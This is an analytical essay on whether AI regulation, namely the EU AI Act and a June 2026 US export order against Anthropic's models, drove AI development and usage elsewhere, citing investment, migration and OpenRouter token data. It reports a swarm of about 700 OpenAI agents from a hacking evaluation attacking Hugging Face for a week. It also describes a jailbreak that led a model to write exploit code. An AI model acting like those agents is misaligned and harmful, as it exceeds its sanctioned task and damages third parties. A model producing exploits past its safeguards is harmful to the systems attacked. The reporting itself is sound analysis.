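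Europe's share of world computing power may have fallen slightly in recent times. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI, puts it at roughly 5% in 2026, down from 6% or 7% in early 2025. But the forecast has world computing power currently growing about 2.2-fold a year, so Europe's own total still grew by well over half. Its share may rise to 8% in 2028 as companies finish data centres they have already announced, then fall back to about 5% by 2031.

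A data centre in Europe does not necessarily serve a European developer. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and some of it is in Europe. Frontier training is even more concentrated. A chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, which covers only models in Epoch's database and uses data up to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated computing power used to train frontier models.

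Data on where researchers move do not show a mass departure from Europe either. Stanford HAI tracks people who have written AI papers, built models or registered inventions, and subtracts departures from arrivals for each country. Among the eight EU countries in the data, Germany and the Netherlands lost a few people in 2025, while Spain and Denmark gained a few. Averaged over twelve months, the eight countries together had a net flow of about –1, compared with +5 for the UK and +26 for the United States.

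The American figure had been 325 in 2022. If the Act had sent many researchers to the United States, that number should have risen as the Act took effect, but it fell by more than 90%. American immigration policy may have made the United States harder to enter, so the figure could miss researchers who wanted to leave Europe. But those researchers would have stayed where they were or gone somewhere else, and the British inflow is too small to account for many of them.

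LinkedIn data are more favourable to Europe. In 2024, Germany gained 2.1 people with AI skills for every 10,000 LinkedIn members, about twice the American rate, and France gained 0.3. However, LinkedIn counts anyone who lists such skills on their profile, and very few of these people could help train a frontier model. If a few dozen leading researchers had left for California, neither set of data would show it clearly, although it could matter a great deal to a company such as Mistral.

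### How a falling share can mislead

Most claims about Europe's decline use its share of a world total, which can fall even when the amount in Europe grows. Europe's share of the world's private AI investment fell from about 13% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, even though the amount invested in Europe rose, because the world total more than doubled.

*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) shows how general this problem is. One example is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models. In the summer of 2024, the share of comparisons that included Anthropic's Claude models fell from 34.6% to 16.4% after the site added fourteen new models, which took up most of the comparisons. Claude's win rate against the same opponents barely changed.

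The OECD publishes an index, based on LinkedIn data, that measures how fast AI hiring grows relative to all hiring. For the median of 27 European countries, the index was positive from 2018 to 2020, turned negative in 2021, and stayed negative until 2023. It then rose to 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025. The timing alone does not show that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act caused the fall, since the same reasoning would credit the Act's entry into force with the recovery. The index also rises if total hiring falls while AI hiring stays the same, and the provider does not publish the two numbers separately.

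Bertamini and colleagues use the word "displacement" for jobs lost to AI, so their results do not test whether AI work has left Europe, but their warnings still apply to that question. They prove that when only the ratio is available, no amount of extra data or statistical adjustment can separate a real effect from shared ups and downs in the economy. Including many countries also helps less than one would expect. In their main sample of 24 countries, two or three supplied most of the useful variation, so the analysis could have missed any effect smaller than about two to four times the one it estimated. Two versions of the OECD index, downloaded at different times, had opposite signs in at least 81 of 208 cases.

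### Older explanations for the gap

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, examined Europe's weakness in technology for the European Commission in 2024. His report found that 147 "unicorns", start-ups that reached a value of more than $1 billion, were founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021, and that 40 of them moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The AI Act did not exist even as a proposal until the last eight months of that period, so it cannot have caused many of these moves. Other regulation could have contributed. Draghi thinks Europe has too many overlapping digital rules, and he criticises the complexity of both the GDPR and the AI Act.

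A shortage of capital is the best-supported of the other explanations. According to Draghi, the EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital funds, compared with 52% in the United States. European households keep more of their savings in bank deposits, and European pension funds are smaller and more cautious. The shortage matters more for frontier AI than for most software because a developer has to spend huge sums before it has anything to sell. It also explains the timing in 2025, when American investors became willing to make deals worth tens of billions of dollars and European investors did not. TechRepublic's *US-Europe Investment Gap Widens Due to AI Surge* quotes an economist at Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, who attributes most of the growth in American private investment since mid-2023 to AI, but a much smaller share of the growth in the euro area.

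Energy prices probably explain less than people think. European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, according to Draghi. A data centre that uses one gigawatt all year and pays €50 more per megawatt-hour spends about €440 million more a year on electricity. But building and equipping it costs roughly $40 billion, or $8 billion a year if the chips last five years, so the more expensive electricity adds only about 6% to that annual cost. Waiting years for a grid connection is a more serious obstacle, since chips lose value while they sit unused.

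Europe's divided market also makes it harder for start-ups to grow. A start-up that expands from France to Germany faces a different language, different company law and different rules on paying staff in shares. Yet the UK left the EU's single market and still attracts more AI investment than any EU country. It has other advantages, including the English language, a large financial centre and the AI laboratory DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014.

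Pay is the hardest of these causes to measure and may matter most for the best researchers. In June 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. No European developer could match such an offer, regardless of regulation.

All these disadvantages existed before 2021, so they explain why Europe started behind better than they explain why it fell further behind. But they mattered more as frontier AI came to require more money and computing power. A country with little capital could compete when a model costs $1 million to train but drop out when it costs $1 billion, even if nothing about the country has changed.

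### Companies that stayed and companies that left

Mistral is the most important European case because it is the only EU company near the frontier. Three French researchers formerly at DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023, two years after the Commission proposed the Act. Investors valued it at about €2 billion in December 2023, the week negotiators agreed on the law, and at €5.8 billion the following June. In September 2025, a month after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began, it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Most of that money came from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

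Mistral could have moved its headquarters to California at any of these points. It opened an office there but stayed in Paris, and it is investing in data centres in France and Sweden. The Act evidently did not prevent a frontier company from starting and growing in the EU, though Mistral might have grown faster without it.

Mistral remains small by American standards. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* reports Stanford's finding that Mistral's revenue is below $500 million. In the month of Mistral's large funding round, Anthropic raised $13 billion, almost as much as Mistral was worth.

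In 2024, Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known hope in AI, stopped trying to compete in building large language models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that a European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment. The company did not move this work abroad, but its potential customers could buy American models instead.

Some founders who left did mention regulation. In February 2025, Robert Vis, head of the Dutch messaging company Bird, said it would move most of its operations out of Europe, mainly to New York, Singapore and Dubai. He expected European rules to block AI innovation and also complained that skilled technical staff were hard to hire. Bird uses AI in its products but does not develop frontier models.

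A year later, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, who had created the popular AI agent OpenClaw, joined OpenAI and moved to the United States. When people asked why Europe had not kept him, he complained that Europeans responded to new ideas with calls for regulation. The specific laws he objected to were mostly employment laws, including limits on working hours. If his reasons are typical of founders who leave, a lighter AI Act would not have kept them.

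At least one developer, Poolside, moved from the United States to the European Union. The company, which makes models for writing software, set up its headquarters in Paris in 2023, when its founders said Europe's AI researchers had attracted them. It later chose Texas for a very large data centre. These choices suggest that a company can value Europe for hiring but prefer to build its data centres elsewhere.

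### Evidence from data protection law

The nearest precedent for the AI Act is the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Both are market-access rules, and economists have studied the GDPR's effects with proper comparison groups.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals for technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. In an early version of their study, they found that the number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. In later work, they found that foreign investors reduced their investment more than domestic investors did.

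These effects are large, but the comparison itself could account for part of the gap. Suppose that investors would have put $100 million into each region and that the GDPR made them move $10 million from Europe to America. Europe would then have $90 million and America $110 million, a gap of $20 million even though only $10 million had moved. Using America as the comparison group therefore makes the damage to Europe look larger than it is if investment moved there. The study also covers a short period when nobody knew how strictly regulators would apply the law.

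Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and that the number of new apps fell by half. They argue that some of the lost apps would have become popular, since nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. Their estimate relies mainly on comparing the periods before and after the law took effect in May 2018, so other changes in the app store around that time could distort it. Developers mostly gave up their apps rather than taking them to countries with weaker privacy laws, which is evidence that a rule can reduce activity without displacing it.

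A third study is closer to AI because it measures computing. Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European and American companies that used the same cloud provider. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they would have without it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20% increase in the cost of data.

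Together these studies show that market-access rules can hurt local companies even when foreign competitors must obey them too, contrary to what supporters of such rules often say. A young European company may earn nearly all of its revenue in Europe, while an American one can start at home and deal with European law after it has grown, so the same rule affects the European company earlier and more severely. This would also apply to the AI Act, especially its duties for high-risk uses, which cover many small companies.

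No comparable causal study of the AI Act seems to exist. Bertamini and colleagues used a score for each country's AI policy, which rises by one point when the Act enters into force, and found no link between that score and employment growth. But they measured employment in the whole economy, and the Act entered into force in every EU country on the same day, so its effect is hard to estimate from their data. Frontier development would be even harder to study, because the EU has only one developer near the frontier and the Act came during the largest investment boom in AI's history.

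### What compliance costs

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates, common in debates about the Act, that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 and add up to 17% to development costs. Neither figure describes a frontier model. The 17% comes from a 2021 study for the Commission, which calculated compliance costs of about €29,000 a year for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop. Applying that percentage to a model that costs $1 billion would give $170 million, which makes no sense because the cost of writing documentation does not rise in proportion to the number of chips a company uses.

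The €400,000 would be about half a percent of the estimated cost of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The duties for models with systemic risk must cost more, since they include testing, protection against theft and incident reporting. There is no good public estimate of the total, so a deliberately high guess may help. If a developer employs 50 people on European compliance at €400,000 each and pays €10 million for outside testing, it spends €30 million a year, or about $35 million.

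Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training in 2024. The hypothetical compliance bill is 0.7% of that, too little to influence where OpenAI does its research. For Mistral, the bill would be at least 7% of revenue. A fixed cost favours the largest developers, which in Europe are American. Mistral may pay less, because the Commission expects less of smaller providers and any serious developer would run many of the safety tests anyway.

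These sums leave out delay and the risk of fines, which probably worry large companies more than the paperwork does. Uncertainty about what the law requires may also push companies to look for ways around it. Yew and colleagues list many, such as labelling a product as research or adding a nominal human reviewer to an automated system. By mid-2025 they had found little documented use of these tactics, but most of the Act did not yet apply.

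### Whether the rules spread instead

The Brussels effect, in which companies elsewhere adopt European standards, would be the opposite of flight, and there is some evidence for it. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) describes research that found that nearly half of the companies citing the Act in their governance disclosures had no legal duty to follow it. These companies may have adopted European practices because customers or investors expected them to. They may also have mentioned a famous law to look responsible, without changing what they do. A disclosure shows that a company has heard of the Act, but finding out whether its practices changed would require comparing its testing or record-keeping before and after.

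Frontier developers provide slightly better evidence that the Act has influence outside Europe. When a company publishes a summary of its training data or a safety report to satisfy the Commission, people everywhere can read it, so the Act has created some transparency elsewhere. South Korea's general AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also resembles the European one in several respects. But developers had started to publish safety policies before the Act required them, and Meta has excluded Europeans from some of its licences, which shows that a company can treat Europe separately.

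Both predictions could be partly right. Large American companies might adopt European standards everywhere while small European companies struggle with the cost. The Act would then make the leading developers somewhat more careful but leave Europe with fewer developers of its own. That would hurt the European economy, but the customers those European developers would have served would mostly turn to American companies that follow the same rules.

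In June 2026, American restrictions temporarily cut off access to one of Anthropic's models. Austria then reportedly urged the EU to explore how to persuade the company to expand its presence in Europe, arguing that Europe could offer a stable legal system, while a company in the United States was exposed to sudden political decisions. Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, points out that this argument reverses the usual complaint that the AI Act would drive such companies away.

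Toma doubts that the offer could achieve much. A laboratory that moved its offices and legal headquarters to Vienna would still depend on American chips and cloud companies, and the US government could restrict access to either. American companies supply around 70% of Europe's cloud market, he notes. Anthropic has kept its headquarters in San Francisco. The proposal is therefore poor evidence that strict rules attract developers, though it suggests that unpredictable rules may worry them as much as strict ones do.

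### How fear of displacement changed the Act

European governments acted on the fear that regulation would drive AI development elsewhere before they had evidence that it would. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had both warned that strict rules would hold back European developers. The final law kept binding duties but applied the heaviest ones only to the most powerful models. In February 2024, a few weeks after governments had approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and several members of the European Parliament complained that the law had been weakened to protect an independent European champion.

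The Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026, made a larger concession. The duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendment delayed them by sixteen months. It also delayed by a year the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 and presented it as part of a campaign to make Europe more competitive. Draghi had called for a pause two months earlier, and start-ups had warned that the original timetable would force some of them to relocate.

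The delay also had a practical reason. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for complying with the rules, and some governments had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce them. A legislator who did not believe in displacement could have voted for the postponement for this reason alone. It is impossible to say how much each reason counted, but nobody estimated how many companies had left or would leave because of the Act.

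The postponement makes the displacement claim harder to test. If few companies leave Europe in the next two years, it will be hard to tell whether the delay persuaded them to stay or they never meant to go. The free permits in the EU's carbon scheme created the same problem. Here the problem mainly concerns small companies and ordinary products. Frontier developers gained very little from the amendment, because it left their safety duties and the Commission's enforcement powers in place.

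## The American restrictions of June 2026 and the use of Chinese models

The American restrictions of June 2026 are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on displacement at the frontier, because they began and ended on definite dates and customers could switch to Chinese models at once. The American government acted overnight, causing Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for almost three weeks and asking OpenAI to limit a release. The effects of Europe's rules are hard to separate from everything else that happened in AI, because Europe introduced them over several years.

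### The order and its lifting

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were and including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

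Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under American rules, giving a foreign citizen access can count as an export even inside the United States, which is why the order affected Anthropic's staff. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of these controls.

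In its letter, the government did not explain its security concern in any detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and all of them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, attackers could already get elsewhere anything the order kept from them, though the company had an obvious interest in that result.

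Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments.

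Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request before a launch. The limits were tighter than OpenAI had expected, as it could at first release the model to only about 20 partners and the government had to approve each customer (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). This preview began on 26 June, and the general release followed on 9 July (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). OpenAI objected to the process becoming "the long-term default" (OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*).

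### How far this tests a safety rule

A standing safety rule gives companies notice and tells them what they have to do. The June order did neither, and it applied only to Anthropic, which was already in conflict with the government. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary and doubts that the model had seriously alarmed officials. Customers who agreed with that view could treat the order as a quarrel with Anthropic and switch to OpenAI.

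Even so, the outcome of the order was close to what a licensing system is meant to produce. The government stopped a release over a safety concern, the developer strengthened its safeguards, and the model went back on sale.

The order was unusual in ways that could bias the result in either direction. A short suspension should move less work than a permanent rule, because customers who expect a model back within weeks will often wait for it. Fable had also been on sale for only three days, so few companies had built anything on it, and most could go back to whatever they had used the week before. But customers may leave a supplier after a sudden shutdown because they see that they cannot rely on it, even if they never used the withdrawn model.

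### Zhipu's gain and the talk of alternatives

The first company to benefit visibly was Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai and listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) reports that Zhipu's shares rose by more than 30% on 15 June, the first trading day after the order. Zhipu was launching GLM-5.2, a new open-weight model, at about the same time. It posted that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people" and should not be subject to sudden withdrawal.

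The jump in the share price is weak evidence of displacement, because the order and the new model came at the same time. The shares had also gained more than 800% since January, so investors would probably have been enthusiastic without the order. And a share price reflects what investors expect customers to do, which may differ from what customers actually do.

Buyers and governments began to discuss alternatives, but many of these were not Chinese. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Gordon quotes, expected companies and governments to explore Mistral, a French developer, and Cohere, a Canadian one, as well as Chinese open models. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to have its own AI. A customer's move from Anthropic to any of these suppliers is evidence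 that activity moves, but not that it moves to less careful actors.

More than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from defenders. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that a blunt restriction could "push workarounds into less transparent channels". Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers would leave American laboratories and go home. All of these warnings date from the first few days, before anyone could know whether they were right.

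### OpenRouter week by week

OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) processed by each model on its service. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a personal blog post, used these counts to calculate each developer's share of tokens in June. The Chinese total below is the sum of the post's figures for DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Tencent and Zhipu.

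| Share of tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status of Fable 5 | Not yet released | Released, then withdrawn | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| Five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |
| Zhipu alone | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

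Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points after the week of the order, and the blog post concludes that most of this went to Zhipu. But the Chinese developers' combined share also fell slightly, because DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent together lost more than Zhipu gained. Some customers surely replaced Claude with GLM-5.2, but the totals suggest that GLM-5.2 mostly took business from older Chinese models.

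The order seems not to have increased Zhipu's traffic on OpenRouter until the company released a new model. From 13 to 15 June, when Fable was unavailable and GLM-5.2 was not yet on OpenRouter, Zhipu's older GLM-5.1 processed 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, compared with an average of about 63 billion before the order. The first two of those days fell on a weekend, but Monday was also below average. Zhipu's traffic then jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 arrived, and to 600 billion the next day. The order may still have brought GLM-5.2 more attention than the model would otherwise have received.

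Any estimate of leakage from these data has to account for growth in total traffic, which rose by about a tenth between the second and fourth weeks. The Chinese developers' weekly traffic would have risen by 2 trillion tokens if they had just kept their share, but it rose by about 1.5 trillion. Anthropic's fell by about 0.3 trillion over the same period. Comparing the two changes without a counterfactual would give a misleadingly high leakage rate of roughly 4.5.

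These numbers are rough. The post counts 29 trillion tokens in the week of the order, whereas Digital Today reports that OpenRouter's own total was 47.1 trillion. The post's count is lower partly because it leaves out the text that models write. The post also gives Zhipu a share of zero in early June, although 63 billion tokens a day would have been nearly 2%. The eight developers it lists account for almost all the traffic in the first two weeks but only 95% in the last. Among those eight alone, the Chinese share rises by 1.4 points after the week of the order instead of falling by 1.8. Either change is small for a period in which the most capable American model disappeared.

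### Before and after June

Chinese models had taken the lead on OpenRouter months before the restrictions. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, puts their share at 61% in February. For the week from 30 March to 5 April, SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* gives 12.96 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 3.03 trillion for American ones, out of 27 trillion in total. The two national figures leave out 11 trillion tokens, probably because they cover only the most popular models. The Chinese share that week was therefore 48% of all tokens or 81% of those with a listed nationality. Because the share depends so heavily on which total is used, it would be a mistake to combine percentages from different reports into one trend.

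In July, after Fable's return, Chinese models took the top five places and carried more than 60% of the traffic, according to Minevich (2026) in *The AI 'death zone' is here*. By mid-September an American model was first again. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna at 17.4 trillion tokens, ahead of a Tencent model at 13.6 trillion, although seven of the top ten models were Chinese. Luna is the fastest of the three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI limited to 20 customers for two weeks, starting in June. That limit evidently did not keep Luna from becoming the most popular model on the service.

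The figures most favourable to the displacement claim cover only American companies. Human Progress' *Chinese AI Models Are Gaining Ground with US Companies* quotes a CNBC report that Chinese models had received more than 30% of these companies' OpenRouter tokens in every week since 8 February, and as much as 46%. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of about 60% for July. The increase is large and roughly coincides with the order, but the share had averaged only 4.5% in the first half of 2025, so it was climbing steeply long before then. Without weekly figures for June, it is impossible to tell whether the order made it climb faster.

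### Price as a rival explanation

Chinese models cost far less. A million output tokens cost $50 with Fable 5 and $3.48 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to Gordon. An OpenRouter employee estimated that Chinese open models are generally 60% to 90% cheaper than American ones (The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*). Xiaomi cut some of its prices by as much as 99% in May, just before the order, which could easily explain why its share grew in June.

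Companies that switched usually mention cost. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters moved document-review work from Claude to its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Thomson Reuters technology chief said that companies could get useful results at lower cost by specialising an open model.

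Control is the other common reason for using Chinese models, and it is harder to separate from the order. A company that has downloaded a model can adapt it freely and need not worry that the US government will cut off access. The order probably made that advantage more obvious, even to companies already considering a switch because of price.

Many American customers pay hosting companies to run Chinese models in the United States so that their data stays there (Michigan Public, *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026). For these customers, the risk depends both on how the Chinese developer trained the model and on how carefully the American host monitors its use.

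### Tokens, spending and the wider market

Token counts exaggerate how much business has moved to cheap models. Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens in the summer of 2026 but received roughly half of the spending, according to Minevich. Its tokens therefore cost about seven times as much, on average, as everyone else's. Customers evidently paid that price for work they thought cheaper models could not do as well. A developer could lead the token rankings by processing large amounts of routine text while its rivals kept the most valuable work.

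Models also use different numbers of tokens for the same job. In one comparison cited in *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000. If a customer moved one such job from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2, the American token total would fall by 16,000 and the Chinese total would rise by about 42,000.

OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates its annualised revenue in July at $140 million. Since it keeps about 5% of what customers spend (Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*), that implies spending of about $2.8 billion a year. The rankings leave out everything customers buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. People join OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than other customers when they lose access to a model.

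Spending data from a wider group of American businesses show no loss for Anthropic. The payments company Ramp tracks which AI suppliers its customers pay. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, even though Anthropic's best models were unavailable for more than half the month. OpenAI's share fell 0.1 points, to 39.5%. Anthropic's share reached 43.5% in July (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 43.8% in August (Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*).

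Ramp also counts businesses that pay for services such as OpenRouter, as a rough measure of interest in open and Chinese models. Among businesses that spend money on AI, 4.5% used such services in January, 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August. The share grew steadily, with no obvious jump. In June, 93.2% of these users also paid Anthropic, so they had mostly added cheap models to what they already used. But a business that moves half its work from Claude to DeepSeek still counts as an Anthropic customer, so Ramp's adoption figures would not show the change.

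Fable was used too little to cause a large shift to Chinese models. In the month after its return, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic, apparently because of its price. If the proportion was similar on OpenRouter, where Anthropic had about a fifth of the traffic, Fable would have accounted for little more than 1% of all tokens, so Chinese models would have gained little even if every Fable user had switched to one. Demand for Fable may have been higher in June, since it came back with a stricter classifier and some users complained that it had got worse (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). Even so, a much larger shift would require customers to have lost trust in Anthropic's other models, and there is no sign of that in Ramp's figures for the United States.

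The biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of separate data on foreign customers. They had the most reason to leave, because the order was aimed at them and the government could repeat it. But Ramp covers only American businesses, and OpenRouter's totals combine customers from all countries. Large companies and governments also take months to change suppliers. The available data make a large, immediate shift to Chinese models unlikely, but they do not rule out a slower one abroad.

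### Access before release

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security. It created a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days to assess a "covered frontier model" before sharing it with trusted partners. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, says that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that the final order rules out mandatory licensing. Developers usually release a model to the public only after trusted partners have had access, so the public could wait longer than 30 days.

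According to Just Security, the president could not have created a licensing system through the order, because he would have needed a new law from Congress or an existing one to rely on, and the order cited no existing law. The Fable case showed that export control law could have an effect similar to licensing. A developer that knows the government can take its model off the market has a strong reason to accept a voluntary review.

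By late June, critics were already calling the result licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as a "de facto involuntary" approval system and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6. The government reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, calls it voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) also treated the framework as de facto licensing. It was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether developers could share them with other governments.

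Some analysts expect this system to cause displacement. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warns that it could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers win foreign sales. The danger depends on how long the delay is compared with the American lead. DeepSeek estimated in 2026 that it was three to six months behind the frontier. A 30-day review would use up between a sixth and a third of such a lead, while the 90 days in the earlier draft would have used up at least half. But this applies to the lead in products on sale. The developer can keep improving its models during the review, so its research lead may hardly shrink.

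Secrecy causes problems that a published rule would not. Foreign customers cannot judge how likely they are to lose a model if they do not know what the government is testing for. Developers may also become less open with officials. An anonymous legal expert told Bloomberg Government that after the June order, a developer might ask why it should cooperate voluntarily. Anthropic responded to the order by offering the government earlier access to its models, but it also asked for binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer.

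### Use without release

A developer can avoid a rule that applies only to released models by keeping its models internal. In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to withhold future frontier models from release, and that many of them no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release.

The danger of the models prompted that debate, so it is not in itself evidence of displacement. A company might hold back such a model regardless of the law. To blame the framework, we would need evidence that companies kept models internal that they would otherwise have released. The one clear example so far is GPT-5.6, which most customers received 13 days after the preview began. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to release their models, since they need revenue to pay for the next ones.

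Whether internal use is safer depends on the kind of risk. Keeping a model internal greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse it for a cyberattack, as long as nobody steals it, but it does much less to prevent loss of control. The attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, grew out of a hacking evaluation. About 700 agents took part in the seven-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an independent review that Nolan cites. A rule on releases would not have prevented the attack, because it began in OpenAI's own tests.

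A developer can also use an unreleased model to build its successors. The longer it does so, the further its internal capabilities may get ahead of what outsiders have seen. Risk can then rise even if the company is as careful as before, because the system is more powerful and fewer people are able to notice a mistake. A review before release lets the government examine models that it might otherwise see only on launch day, but a model that a company never intends to share would not trigger the review.

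The June order did not have this loophole, because it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. But it left American employees free to use the models, and it restricted who had access rather than how safely they used it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for mandatory incident reports and greater visibility into internal use. Such requirements would give developers less reason to keep a model internal to escape scrutiny. They would also help show whether release rules lead developers to do this, since developers rarely publish when they finished training a model or how long they used it before release.

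## How capable and how careful the likely beneficiaries are

If a law bound every developer in the United States, the strongest competitors outside its reach would be Chinese companies. Many of their best models are open-weight. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, begins its account in 2022. The American government restricted exports of advanced chips that October, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. Chinese developers had to catch up with less computing power, and open-weight models soon became central to their efforts.

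### The gap between models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as high on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew daily after that because nobody released a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

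These gaps are between released models. American developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka notes, so their research lead could be longer.

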